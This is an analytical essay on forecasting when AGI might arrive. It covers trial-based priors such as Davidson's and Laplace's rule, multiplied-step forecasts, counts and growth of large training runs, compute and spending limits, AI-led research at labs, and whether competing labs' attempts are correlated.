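One of his methods for compute converts growth in compute into an equivalent amount of research. Image-recognition algorithms had become 44 times as efficient in seven years (between five and six doublings), while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore took one doubling of research effort to be worth about five doublings of compute. On these inputs, the 231 trials in a tenfold rise in compute count as about eleven normal years of research. This method gave a 7% probability by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. His other methods, which drew on the computation in a human lifetime or in evolution, mostly gave higher probabilities. One of them used the even prior with his own end points. His central figure for compute was 15%.

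| What counts as a trial | Failed trials, 1956–2020 | Trials expected, 2020–2036 | Central estimate of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | about 670 | about 170 | 8% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | about 4,100 | about 770 to 1,470 | 15% |

To combine the three, Davidson initially gave each 30% of the weight and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights on the lack of AGI by 2020, which reduced the weight of any version that had made early success likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

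These figures are from 2021, and the compute forecasts behind them are out of date. His lower assumption about spending implied growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude over the sixteen years. At fourfold growth a year, that increase would take five and a half years.

Still, the 7%-to-13% method can be rerun with faster growth. If compute has grown fourfold a year since 2020 and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the method gives a 1.2% chance that it arrives in 2027. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the chance is 0.3%. The speed of the scale-up therefore matters about as much here as it did under the even prior, so the fourth line of the argument still holds. But the 1.2% chance is only about a fifth of the 6% in the ten-order example, which uses the same growth rate but different assumptions about difficulty. The even prior puts an upper limit on difficulty, while Davidson's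 starting figure of 1/300 leaves a large probability that AGI needs far more than anyone will soon spend on it.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is that the answer depends on how a trial is defined, since the central estimates run from 4% to 15%. The choice doesn't always matter. If a forecaster first decides that AGI had, say, a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years, dividing those years into months or days gives the same forecast, because there are more trials but each has a smaller chance. Davidson used steps much smaller than 1% in his calculations. But defining trials by compute instead of years changes the theory, because it assumes that compute drives progress. Davidson responded by averaging the definitions, which is a fair way to express uncertainty about them but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

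The model also assumes that every trial has the same hidden chance of success, so AGI was as likely to appear in 1957 as in any later year. Readers of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* argued about this assumption on the forum LessWrong. One called it "obvious nonsense", saying that the first attempts at any particular invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another replied that research often does work like a lottery, citing Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light-bulb filaments before finding one that worked. The first reader answered that inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric bulb in hundreds of years of trying, and that dozens of working designs already existed by Edison's time.

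Both seem right about different periods. Constant odds are a reasonable approximation for a few years of searching with existing tools, but a poor one for the whole history of a technology. If the early attempts at AGI were hopeless, their failure is almost no evidence about the chances of present ones. Davidson's first reply was that anyone who thinks so can choose a later start date, which, as shown above, hardly changes the central estimate. A later start date excludes the early failures, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the prerequisites for AGI have only recently been met, in which case the chance per trial could now be far higher than 1/300.

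Davidson also replied that the model doesn't need the hidden chance. With one virtual success, it gives a probability of (k − 1)/(k − 1 + n) that AGI needs more than n trials' worth of input. One can treat that as uncertainty about a fixed threshold, with no randomness in any individual trial. He thought that any other reasonable distribution with the same starting assumptions would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that his argument for this wasn't conclusive.

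A more serious weakness is that the model leaves out what researchers can see of current AI systems. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Such a person wouldn't know whether the latest systems can barely recognise a cat or can prove open conjectures. He accepted that this makes the forecasts for the first few years too high, because people could see in 2021 that AGI was not imminent. He suggested correcting this by assuming that there would be no AGI by 2025, which lowers the 8% to 4.6%.

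Ignoring what researchers can observe can also make a forecast too low. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will have recorded 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in that time is then 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% at the end of 2020. In those six years, language models advanced from GPT-3 to systems that work as agents for hours, but the forecasting model counts the period only as six more failures. Davidson intended his figure as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and that evidence should now count for more than his figure.

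### When one success is not enough

All these calculations assume that a single success produces AGI. Suppose instead that AGI requires three breakthroughs, perhaps in memory, planning and learning from few examples, and that each trial has a 2% chance of producing the next one. In fifty trials, the chances of exactly zero, one and two successes are 36.4%, 37.2% and 18.6%. That leaves about an 8% chance of three or more, compared with a 64% chance of at least one.

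Extra trials raise the chance of success proportionally more when three successes are needed than when one is enough. Doubling the number of trials from fifty to a hundred raises the chance of at least one success from 64% to 87%, but it raises the chance of three or more from 8% to 32%. The chance also depends on how the trials are organized. If each breakthrough has its own series of fifty trials, the chance of getting all three is 0.64 cubed, or 26%.

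Davidson built a version of his model along these lines, in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. This raised his forecast from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because he kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. Several achievements are very unlikely to all happen in the early decades, so holding the total fixed makes AGI more likely in later decades, including the years to 2036. He argued that his figure of 1/300 already allowed for AGI being a combination of achievements, since many of the past technologies he based it on were combinations too.

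He also assumed that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, but nothing about how many. The forecast falls sharply if several are missing. Davidson worked through a case in which each missing achievement follows Laplace's rule and so has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If three are missing and they are independent, the chance that all of them arrive by then is 0.2 cubed, or 0.8%. The chance that all three arrive by 2120 is 22%.

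But independence is a very strong assumption. Under it, the probability would still be 0.8% if AGI had originally required a thousand achievements and researchers had already managed 997 of them. In reality, people would take that record as a sign that the last three were within reach. Davidson called the assumption fairly unrealistic, though he thought the combined model would be an improvement as long as the assumption roughly held for two of the achievements.

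The best-known forecast of this kind is from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, and listed ten things that must happen by 2043 for it to exist. Five are technical:

- somebody invents the necessary algorithms (60%);
- somebody finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do (40%);
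- the cost of running it falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16%);
- cheap, capable robots become available in large numbers (60%);
- the production of chips and electric power expands massively (46%).

These probabilities multiply to 1.1%. The other five conditions are that regulation, delays caused by AI itself, wars, pandemics and economic depressions don't push the date past 2043. Together they have a 38% chance of all holding, which lowers the total to 0.4%.

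No single step looks especially pessimistic, and most have better than even odds. But ten steps averaging 58% multiply to 0.4%, and the average would have to be 79% for the product to reach even 10%. The two forecasters recognised that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small. They answered the charge that their method ignored other routes to AGI by saying they had kept the steps general enough to apply whatever the technology looked like.

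In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one reader objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent, and that the paper's events are not. Cheap computation and a huge expansion of chip production, for example, tend to go together. If ten steps each have a 58% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.4% if they are independent, but 58% if they always succeed or fail together.

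The objection is too strong mathematically, because the chance of A and B together is the chance of A times the chance of B given that A has happened, whether or not they are independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. For instance, they had assumed that chip factories would be built much faster than they would otherwise have expected. It is still unclear whether they adjusted the numbers enough, because it is hard to imagine a world that already has the algorithms, the fast learning, the cheap computation and the robots, and to judge how much money would then go into chips.

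Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a project can succeed even if some factors turn out badly. Suppose a project depends on five independent factors, each equally likely to turn out better or worse than average. If it succeeds when they are better than average on balance, its chance of success is one half, but a forecaster who requires every factor to be better than average will put it at 1 in 32. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and a war might delay AGI without preventing it. The forecasters replied that they had counted only disruptions severe enough to push AGI past 2043, and that their probabilities were conditional. That answers the point about war, but even correct conditional probabilities give too low a forecast if AGI could arrive without meeting all ten conditions.

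The list also requires more than the dice argument needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances in AI by 2043, and said they would have given a looser definition of AGI better odds. A system that automated AI research would be transformative even without robots, and it could then work on cheaper computation and better robots. Christiano thought such automation would radically shorten the path to AGI and was among the most important considerations in forecasting it. On that view, several of the ten steps are likely consequences of an earlier breakthrough, and a forecaster who treats them as further hurdles will put the date of AGI too late.

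## How many attempts there are, and how long their growth can last

The formulas for repeated trials require a number of trials. For AI training, that number could range from four to more than a billion, depending on what counts as an attempt.

### Large runs

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half its estimate for GPT-4. In mid-2025 the list had 33 publicly disclosed models, and Epoch AI had found 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Opus estimate was speculative.

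Even 33 is probably too high a count of separate attempts. Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions of models already on its list, so Llama 3.1 appears only once. But o1 and o3 have their own entries, even though OpenAI probably built both on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also listed. Three more entries are video generators, which are unlikely to automate research.

However, a public list misses models that developers do not release. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published a chart of the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the data included three unreleased models from August, September and November.

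Forecasters expect the number of large runs to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausibly between 10 and 80) and 235 by 2030. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

These totals rise so fast partly because the thresholds stay fixed while compute gets cheaper. Far fewer models use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Historically, the median was three a year, and Epoch AI's central projection for 2030 is 11. If a transformative capability needs roughly the largest scale anyone can afford, only those few runs could produce it.

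The projected number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP may also be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reported that some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. On LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for larger exceptions, and guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a leading developer usually stays below the threshold, 30 models above it by the start of 2027 seems unlikely, though 10 is still possible.

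### Experiments and new scales

The number of attempts is far larger if experiments are included. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, which left about $4.5 billion for everything else. At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour that Denain and Wu assume, $4.5 billion would buy at least 1.5 billion GPU hours, enough to train more than a billion of the smallest models in Lourie and colleagues' experiments.

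The same money would have paid for about 94 runs per final run if each had cost a tenth as much as a typical final run. Both figures are upper limits, because the $4.5 billion also paid for artificial training data and other research. Still, they show that a forecaster would have to know how large the experiments were to estimate the number of attempts, and companies rarely publish that.

Some runs also repeat what another company has already found. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work, skip many experiments, and spend more of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The evidence from three companies is inconclusive. But to the extent that followers do copy, counting their runs overstates how much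 they add to the search for new methods.

On the threshold reading, an attempt is a new amount of compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), for a total factor of about 10,000, or four new orders of magnitude. The increase since 2010 is about ten orders of magnitude. A language model that Johns Hopkins University researchers published that year took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, while Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

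But nearly all of that growth came before 2025. Grok-3 had already used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP when xAI released it in February 2025, so Grok 4 raised the known record by less than a tenth. In Davidson's model, where each 1% increase in the record is a trial, that adds eight trials, whereas a year of fivefold growth would add 162. On the threshold reading, developers have recently gained almost no new chances from raw compute, unless somebody has made a much larger run without disclosing it. Any new chances must have come mainly from better methods.

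The lull has at least two explanations. One is a shortage of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. The other is that researchers found ways to improve models with less compute, so the largest possible run was no longer the best use of the chips. Both suggest the lull is temporary. Epoch AI likewise expected training compute to return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long", because companies had kept building data centres while their training runs stayed small.

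### Money, chips and algorithms

Most of the growth in training compute has come from increased spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying these rates gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

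Companies are still increasing their budgets at about this rate. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute in the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, and the length of the run stays the same, its share of the supply doubles every year. At that rate, if the largest run used a tenth of the world's chips today, its successor in a little over three years would need all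 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so the share has some room to grow, but it cannot keep doubling for long.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The estimates given earlier were threefold and tenfold a year, the second with a very wide interval. Nesov's guess for 2026, in backslashN's thread, was that methods developed after Fable 5.0's pretraining improved efficiency about threefold. McCandlish's disclosure is better evidence that efficiency has improved a great deal. If Anthropic trained models at the frontier of capabilities with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, it used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

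A method that is three times as efficient lets a laboratory train three models of the old quality with the compute once needed for one. This holds at every scale only if the method helps equally at every scale, and some important methods don't. In the experiments described earlier, the transformer's advantage over an older design roughly quadrupled between 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the relationship is a power law, each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.6 times as large. Two measurements so far below today's training scale can't show how long that continues, but they do create a problem for the dice argument, because the number of extra attempts a better algorithm allows can depend on the size of the training runs.

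Small experiments gain the least from a method whose advantage grows with scale. If the advantage is slight or absent at the sizes researchers can test, they may reject the method. A laboratory's chances to discover such methods therefore depend on how many fairly large experiments it can run, and even a huge number of tiny ones is a poor substitute.

Efficiency gains that grow with scale also make it harder to treat algorithms and compute as separate inputs. Suppose a developer already uses the transformer and trains its next model with ten times the compute. Measured against the older design, effective compute rises about 26-fold, so a statistician would record a 2.6-fold gain in efficiency even though nobody had invented anything. If compute growth slows, this part of measured algorithmic progress slows too.

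### Experiments that AI agents run

Until recently, people had to write the code for most experiments, start them and interpret the results. AI agents now do much of this work, so companies may be able to run more experiments without hiring anyone. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August.

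To get this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. At the level Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Under 1% of the work was at that level in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none was fully autonomous.

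The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, even though Claude graded its own model family. But leading a quarter of the work does not mean running a quarter more experiments, because Claude might take over tasks that people did just as quickly, or tasks, such as writing reports, that have little effect on the number of experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of progress and found that it had risen, probably in large part because of AI's help.

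Agents also need chips to run experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* explains why even a large speed-up in engineering raises overall progress by much less. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data. If a laboratory's GPUs are busy, an agent that can design a thousand experiments overnight cannot run them all. It can still help by making experiments smaller, finding bugs before they waste a run, or choosing better ideas to test.

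The compute for experiments is growing, but experiments compete with larger final runs for the same chips, and they may have to grow too. OpenAI's spending is rising threefold a year, and with chips giving 49% more performance per dollar, that buys about 4.5 times as much compute each year. Suppose a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, OpenAI can afford about 10% fewer such experiments each year, while Anthropic, whose spending is growing fourfold, can afford about 20% more. These figures are rough because both companies' spending includes the cost of serving customers. If the largest runs instead stay the same size, as they recently have, the number of experiments OpenAI can afford grows about 4.5-fold a year.

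### Why growth may slow

One reason to expect a slowdown is that bigger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated that every further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, meaning the time between planning an AI model and deploying it. The delay grows because each increase in scale runs into a slower kind of construction:

| What limits the project | Investment in compute | Lead time |
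|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expected investors to scale up about tenfold at a time and wait for each model's results before paying for the next step, because they don't know whether the next model will pay for itself. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between steps. On the trend at the time, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips in about 2030, but lead times would push that back to about 2035. This estimate is for a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year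 or two if companies gave them a larger share of it.

Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument that a slowdown was likely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though most projects of that size take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before its release. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one.

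So far the slowdown has been milder than the argument implied. Epoch AI assumed in its calculation that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company's compute budget for 2026 was roughly triple that for 2025. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips, a widely used GPU, by January 2028. That is more than twice the capacity of the largest data centre known in November 2026. But a one-gigawatt data centre still takes about two years to build, and nobody has yet tested the last row of the table.

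Developers can also increase the compute in a run by training for longer, but they are nearing a practical limit. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend leading models will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. To keep compute growing as fast once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster or spread each run over several data centres.

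Money is the most important limit in the long run, because spending has driven most of the growth in training compute. One calculation in an online discussion assumes that a developer builds a training system for about $140 billion in 2028, enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If spending then stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which is 1.4-fold a year in this calculation. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than twenty years, compared with about six for the previous one.

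Another participant thought this too pessimistic. If chip production grew by 30% a year and each chip improved by 20%, available compute would grow by 56% a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Chip designers might also cut their profit margins, though that would help only once. There was also a worry that if spending on chips stopped growing, research on better chips might too, and then prices might not keep falling. These disagreements affect how severe the slowdown would be, but both growth rates are far below today's fivefold. Growth could continue at today's pace only if AI earned enough to justify clusters costing trillions of dollars.

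Reinforcement learning also faces a limit. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of the model's performance on a mathematics contest. In one, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. Earlier studies had estimated that a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used to answer is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the typical step from one GPT generation to the next. Matching such a step with reinforcement learning would therefore take roughly a millionfold increase.

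At first, such increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning used so little of it. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute by July 2025.

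This argument is a good one for the methods of 2024 and 2025, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of company charts, some without numbers on the compute axis, and mostly from one contest. It also assumes that the method stays the same. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so their gains cannot have come from a millionfold increase in anything. Either reinforcement learning became more efficient, or the gains came from elsewhere, such as better pretraining or more computation while answering, which would not add any training runs.

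Companies may also choose to slow down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but argued that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. A limit on loss alone would let companies keep expanding reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss does not depend on it. Anthropic has delayed one pretraining run until January 2027. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guessed that the run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4.

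### A peak in the yearly chance

If inputs grow quickly for a few more years and then slow down, the yearly chance of AGI should be highest during the fast growth and lower afterwards. Aschenbrenner summarized this in 2024 as "this decade or bust". Under the even prior with ten orders of magnitude left, the yearly chance drops from 7% to about 1.5% when annual growth slows from fivefold to 1.4-fold.

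The two outcomes need not be equally likely, though the phrase makes them sound that way. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would be two orders of magnitude above Grok 4. In the ten-order example, those two orders carry only a 20% chance of AGI, so there would be an 80% chance that AGI had not arrived when the slow period began. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic because he counted effective compute. Better algorithms could keep raising it after spending levels off, particularly if AI takes over more of the research, but the researchers or agents would have to find them with compute that was no longer growing quickly.

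The peak in the yearly chance also depends on the threshold reading. Developers will keep training models after the largest run stops growing, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP gets cheaper every year, so more companies can afford one. On the chance reading, each of those runs is a new roll of the dice, and the yearly chance could keep rising after the scale-up ends. It would fall only if the number of runs fell or if repeated failure persuaded people that each run's chance was smaller than they had thought. Someone who accepts that more runs mean more chances therefore needs a further reason to expect the yearly chance to fall sharply after this decade.

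Forecasters who speak of AGI or automation may also mean different events. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, a more demanding event. Both forecasts could be right, because a model could match a typical person at cognitive tasks years before AI took over all the work that people do.

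Legg's forecast implies a yearly chance of about 60%, while Erdil's, spread evenly over the years, implies about 5%. The example with ten orders of magnitude gives 7%, which is much closer to Erdil's figure. No plausible number of training runs or orders of magnitude would raise that 7% to 60%, so Legg's confidence must rest mostly on how capable current systems already are.

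## Whether the attempts differ, and whether they include the missing idea

Shulman thought AGI was unusually likely to arrive in this period because its inputs were growing unusually fast. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that this follows "only if we're actually scaling up all the needed inputs". He thinks AGI probably needs several new ideas about intelligence, and that the supply of such ideas is growing much more slowly than compute.

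Benson-Tilsen means large ideas, comparable to universal computation (the discovery that a single machine can carry out any computation) or gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of parameters that modern training relies on). In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, he said that most people never have such an idea, a lucky few have one, and only an exceptional genius has several.

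Many people have joined AI research, but he doubts that this helps much. The new researchers are "correlated with each other", and many work on enlarging, applying or varying existing methods. Some ideas also depend on earlier ones. If three ideas are missing, and each takes at least five years to develop from the one before, no number of researchers can deliver all three in under fifteen years.

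For forecasting, Benson-Tilsen suggested starting from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to happen one after another. Suppose three ideas are missing and each takes ten years on average. The chance that all three arrive within ten years is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + ½) = 8%

If the ideas don't all arrive in the first ten years, the chance that the last one arrives in the next ten is 26%. The yearly chance therefore rises with time, whereas on Shulman's argument it is highest while compute is growing fastest. Effort can still matter a great deal in this model, since if extra researchers halved each wait, the chance of getting all the ideas in the first ten years would be 32%.

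Benson-Tilsen originally gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median date around 2075. In the 2025 debate he put the chance by 2030 at about 1% or less, while Demski gave figures from 30% to 60% for roughly the same period.

Demski doubted that the missing ideas are so large, because ordinary algorithms often become ten or a hundred times faster when somebody works on them, and AI researchers can test an idea and try another if it fails. Benson-Tilsen answered that laboratories aren't working on the missing ideas, so working faster doesn't bring the laboratories much closer to finding them.

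One reader of the debate wondered whether AI development was a matter of "shots on goal". Just as humanity may have to raise a billion people to get the one who advances a particular science, AI developers might need many tries for one success. Benson-Tilsen replied that all people share the basic machinery of intelligence, while AI training samples "a very narrow range of Architectures, probably none of which are generally intelligent". He added that a laptop running a random program every five minutes would also produce AGI eventually, but that nobody would base a forecast on that.

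### How alike the laboratories are

If attempts are as correlated as Benson-Tilsen thinks, the leading laboratories should use similar methods and get similar results. The history of reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, fits this. Five companies released one within about five months. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, Google an experimental model in December, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic followed in February.

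The best models' overall scores are close as well. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of general ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Their strengths differ more. GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared the general scores of Claude models with scores calculated from software or mathematics benchmarks alone. Most generations of Claude scored higher on software than overall, and lower on mathematics. But the gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

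The laboratories' models differ, but mostly in emphasis, it seems. A company that wants programmers as customers has good reason to train its models more on programming. That could change which company automates software engineering first, but it is unlikely to give that company an idea about intelligence that the others lack.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled each one's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as

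ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log C + period + developer + remainder

C is training compute. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's own advantage, and the remainder is specific to one model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Models from the same company differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among models from ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, even after adjusting for date and developer. That difference would raise a score from 50% to 78%.

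But this spread reflects deliberate choices as well as luck. Companies build some models for special purposes. They also train small models on the answers of larger ones, and the small models look very efficient because the calculation leaves out the larger models' compute. For the top-scoring models, Mertens and colleagues attributed 80% to 90% of performance to compute, which leaves much less room for other differences between models.

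We would expect similar results if the laboratories share their odds of success, but copying could also produce them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute required to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a company with no chance of making a breakthrough itself could soon match another company's with far less compute.

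The dates of the reasoning models fit either explanation. Google and DeepSeek may already have been close when o1 appeared in September 2024. If so, the idea was within everyone's reach, and having five companies instead of one brought it forward by only a few months. Or they may have copied OpenAI, in which case there may have been several different attempts before o1, and one worked. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what each company was trying before o1 came out.

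Benchmarks also measure what models can already do, while the odds of a breakthrough depend on what later models might do. Models built with two different methods can both score 80% today, even if one method is near its limit. Most research compute goes to experiments rather than final runs, so companies may be trying unusual ideas that outsiders never see. Released models probably use less risky ideas than the average experiment does.

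Even so, the large final runs seem more likely to succeed or fail together than independently, because the companies build on the same published research and quickly adopt each other's successful methods. If so, ten such runs raise the total chance of success much less than ten independent attempts would.

### When the next paradigm might arrive

Someone can accept all this and still expect AGI soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, assumed for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and asked how long a replacement would take.

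He expected AGI to have much in common with today's systems. It will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong after deep learning, with the transformer, introduced in 2017, and the language models built on it. The missing advance may therefore be about as large as the transformer.

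To estimate the wait, Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. The simplest formula that gives his figures is

chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last advance. Nine years have passed since 2017. The chance reaches 50% after another nine years (9 ÷ 18) and 25% after a third of that time, or three years (3 ÷ 12). For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25% point is a little over five years away. He noted that this is about as soon as people who expect language models to become AGI think it will happen.

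This is nearly the same as Laplace's rule of succession, with years as trials and the count starting in 2017. After nine failures, Laplace's rule gives a 3/13, or 23%, chance of success over the next three years. Davidson found that Laplace's rule gives too high a chance at the start, and Lindy's law has the same fault. Someone who applied it in 2018 would have given a successor to the transformer a 50% chance of arriving within a year and an 89% chance by 2026, but by Alexander's own account none has arrived.

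Earlier history doesn't clearly favour the rule either. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron (an early network with several layers), the rule would have given the next big advance a 25% chance of arriving by 1979, but deep learning didn't come until 2010. If one instead assumes that advances arrive at a steady average rate, the estimate depends on where the count begins.

| Method | Chance of another advance within three years |
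|---|---|
| Lindy's law, counting from the transformer (2017) | 25% |
| Steady rate since the first neural networks: three advances in about 75 years | 11% |
| Steady rate since deep learning: one advance in 16 years | 17% |
| Lindy's law, counting from reasoning models (2024) | 60% |

The last row is there because Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If those count, the field produces major advances every few years and another is probably close. Sceptics would say they don't count, because both are ways of training a transformer.

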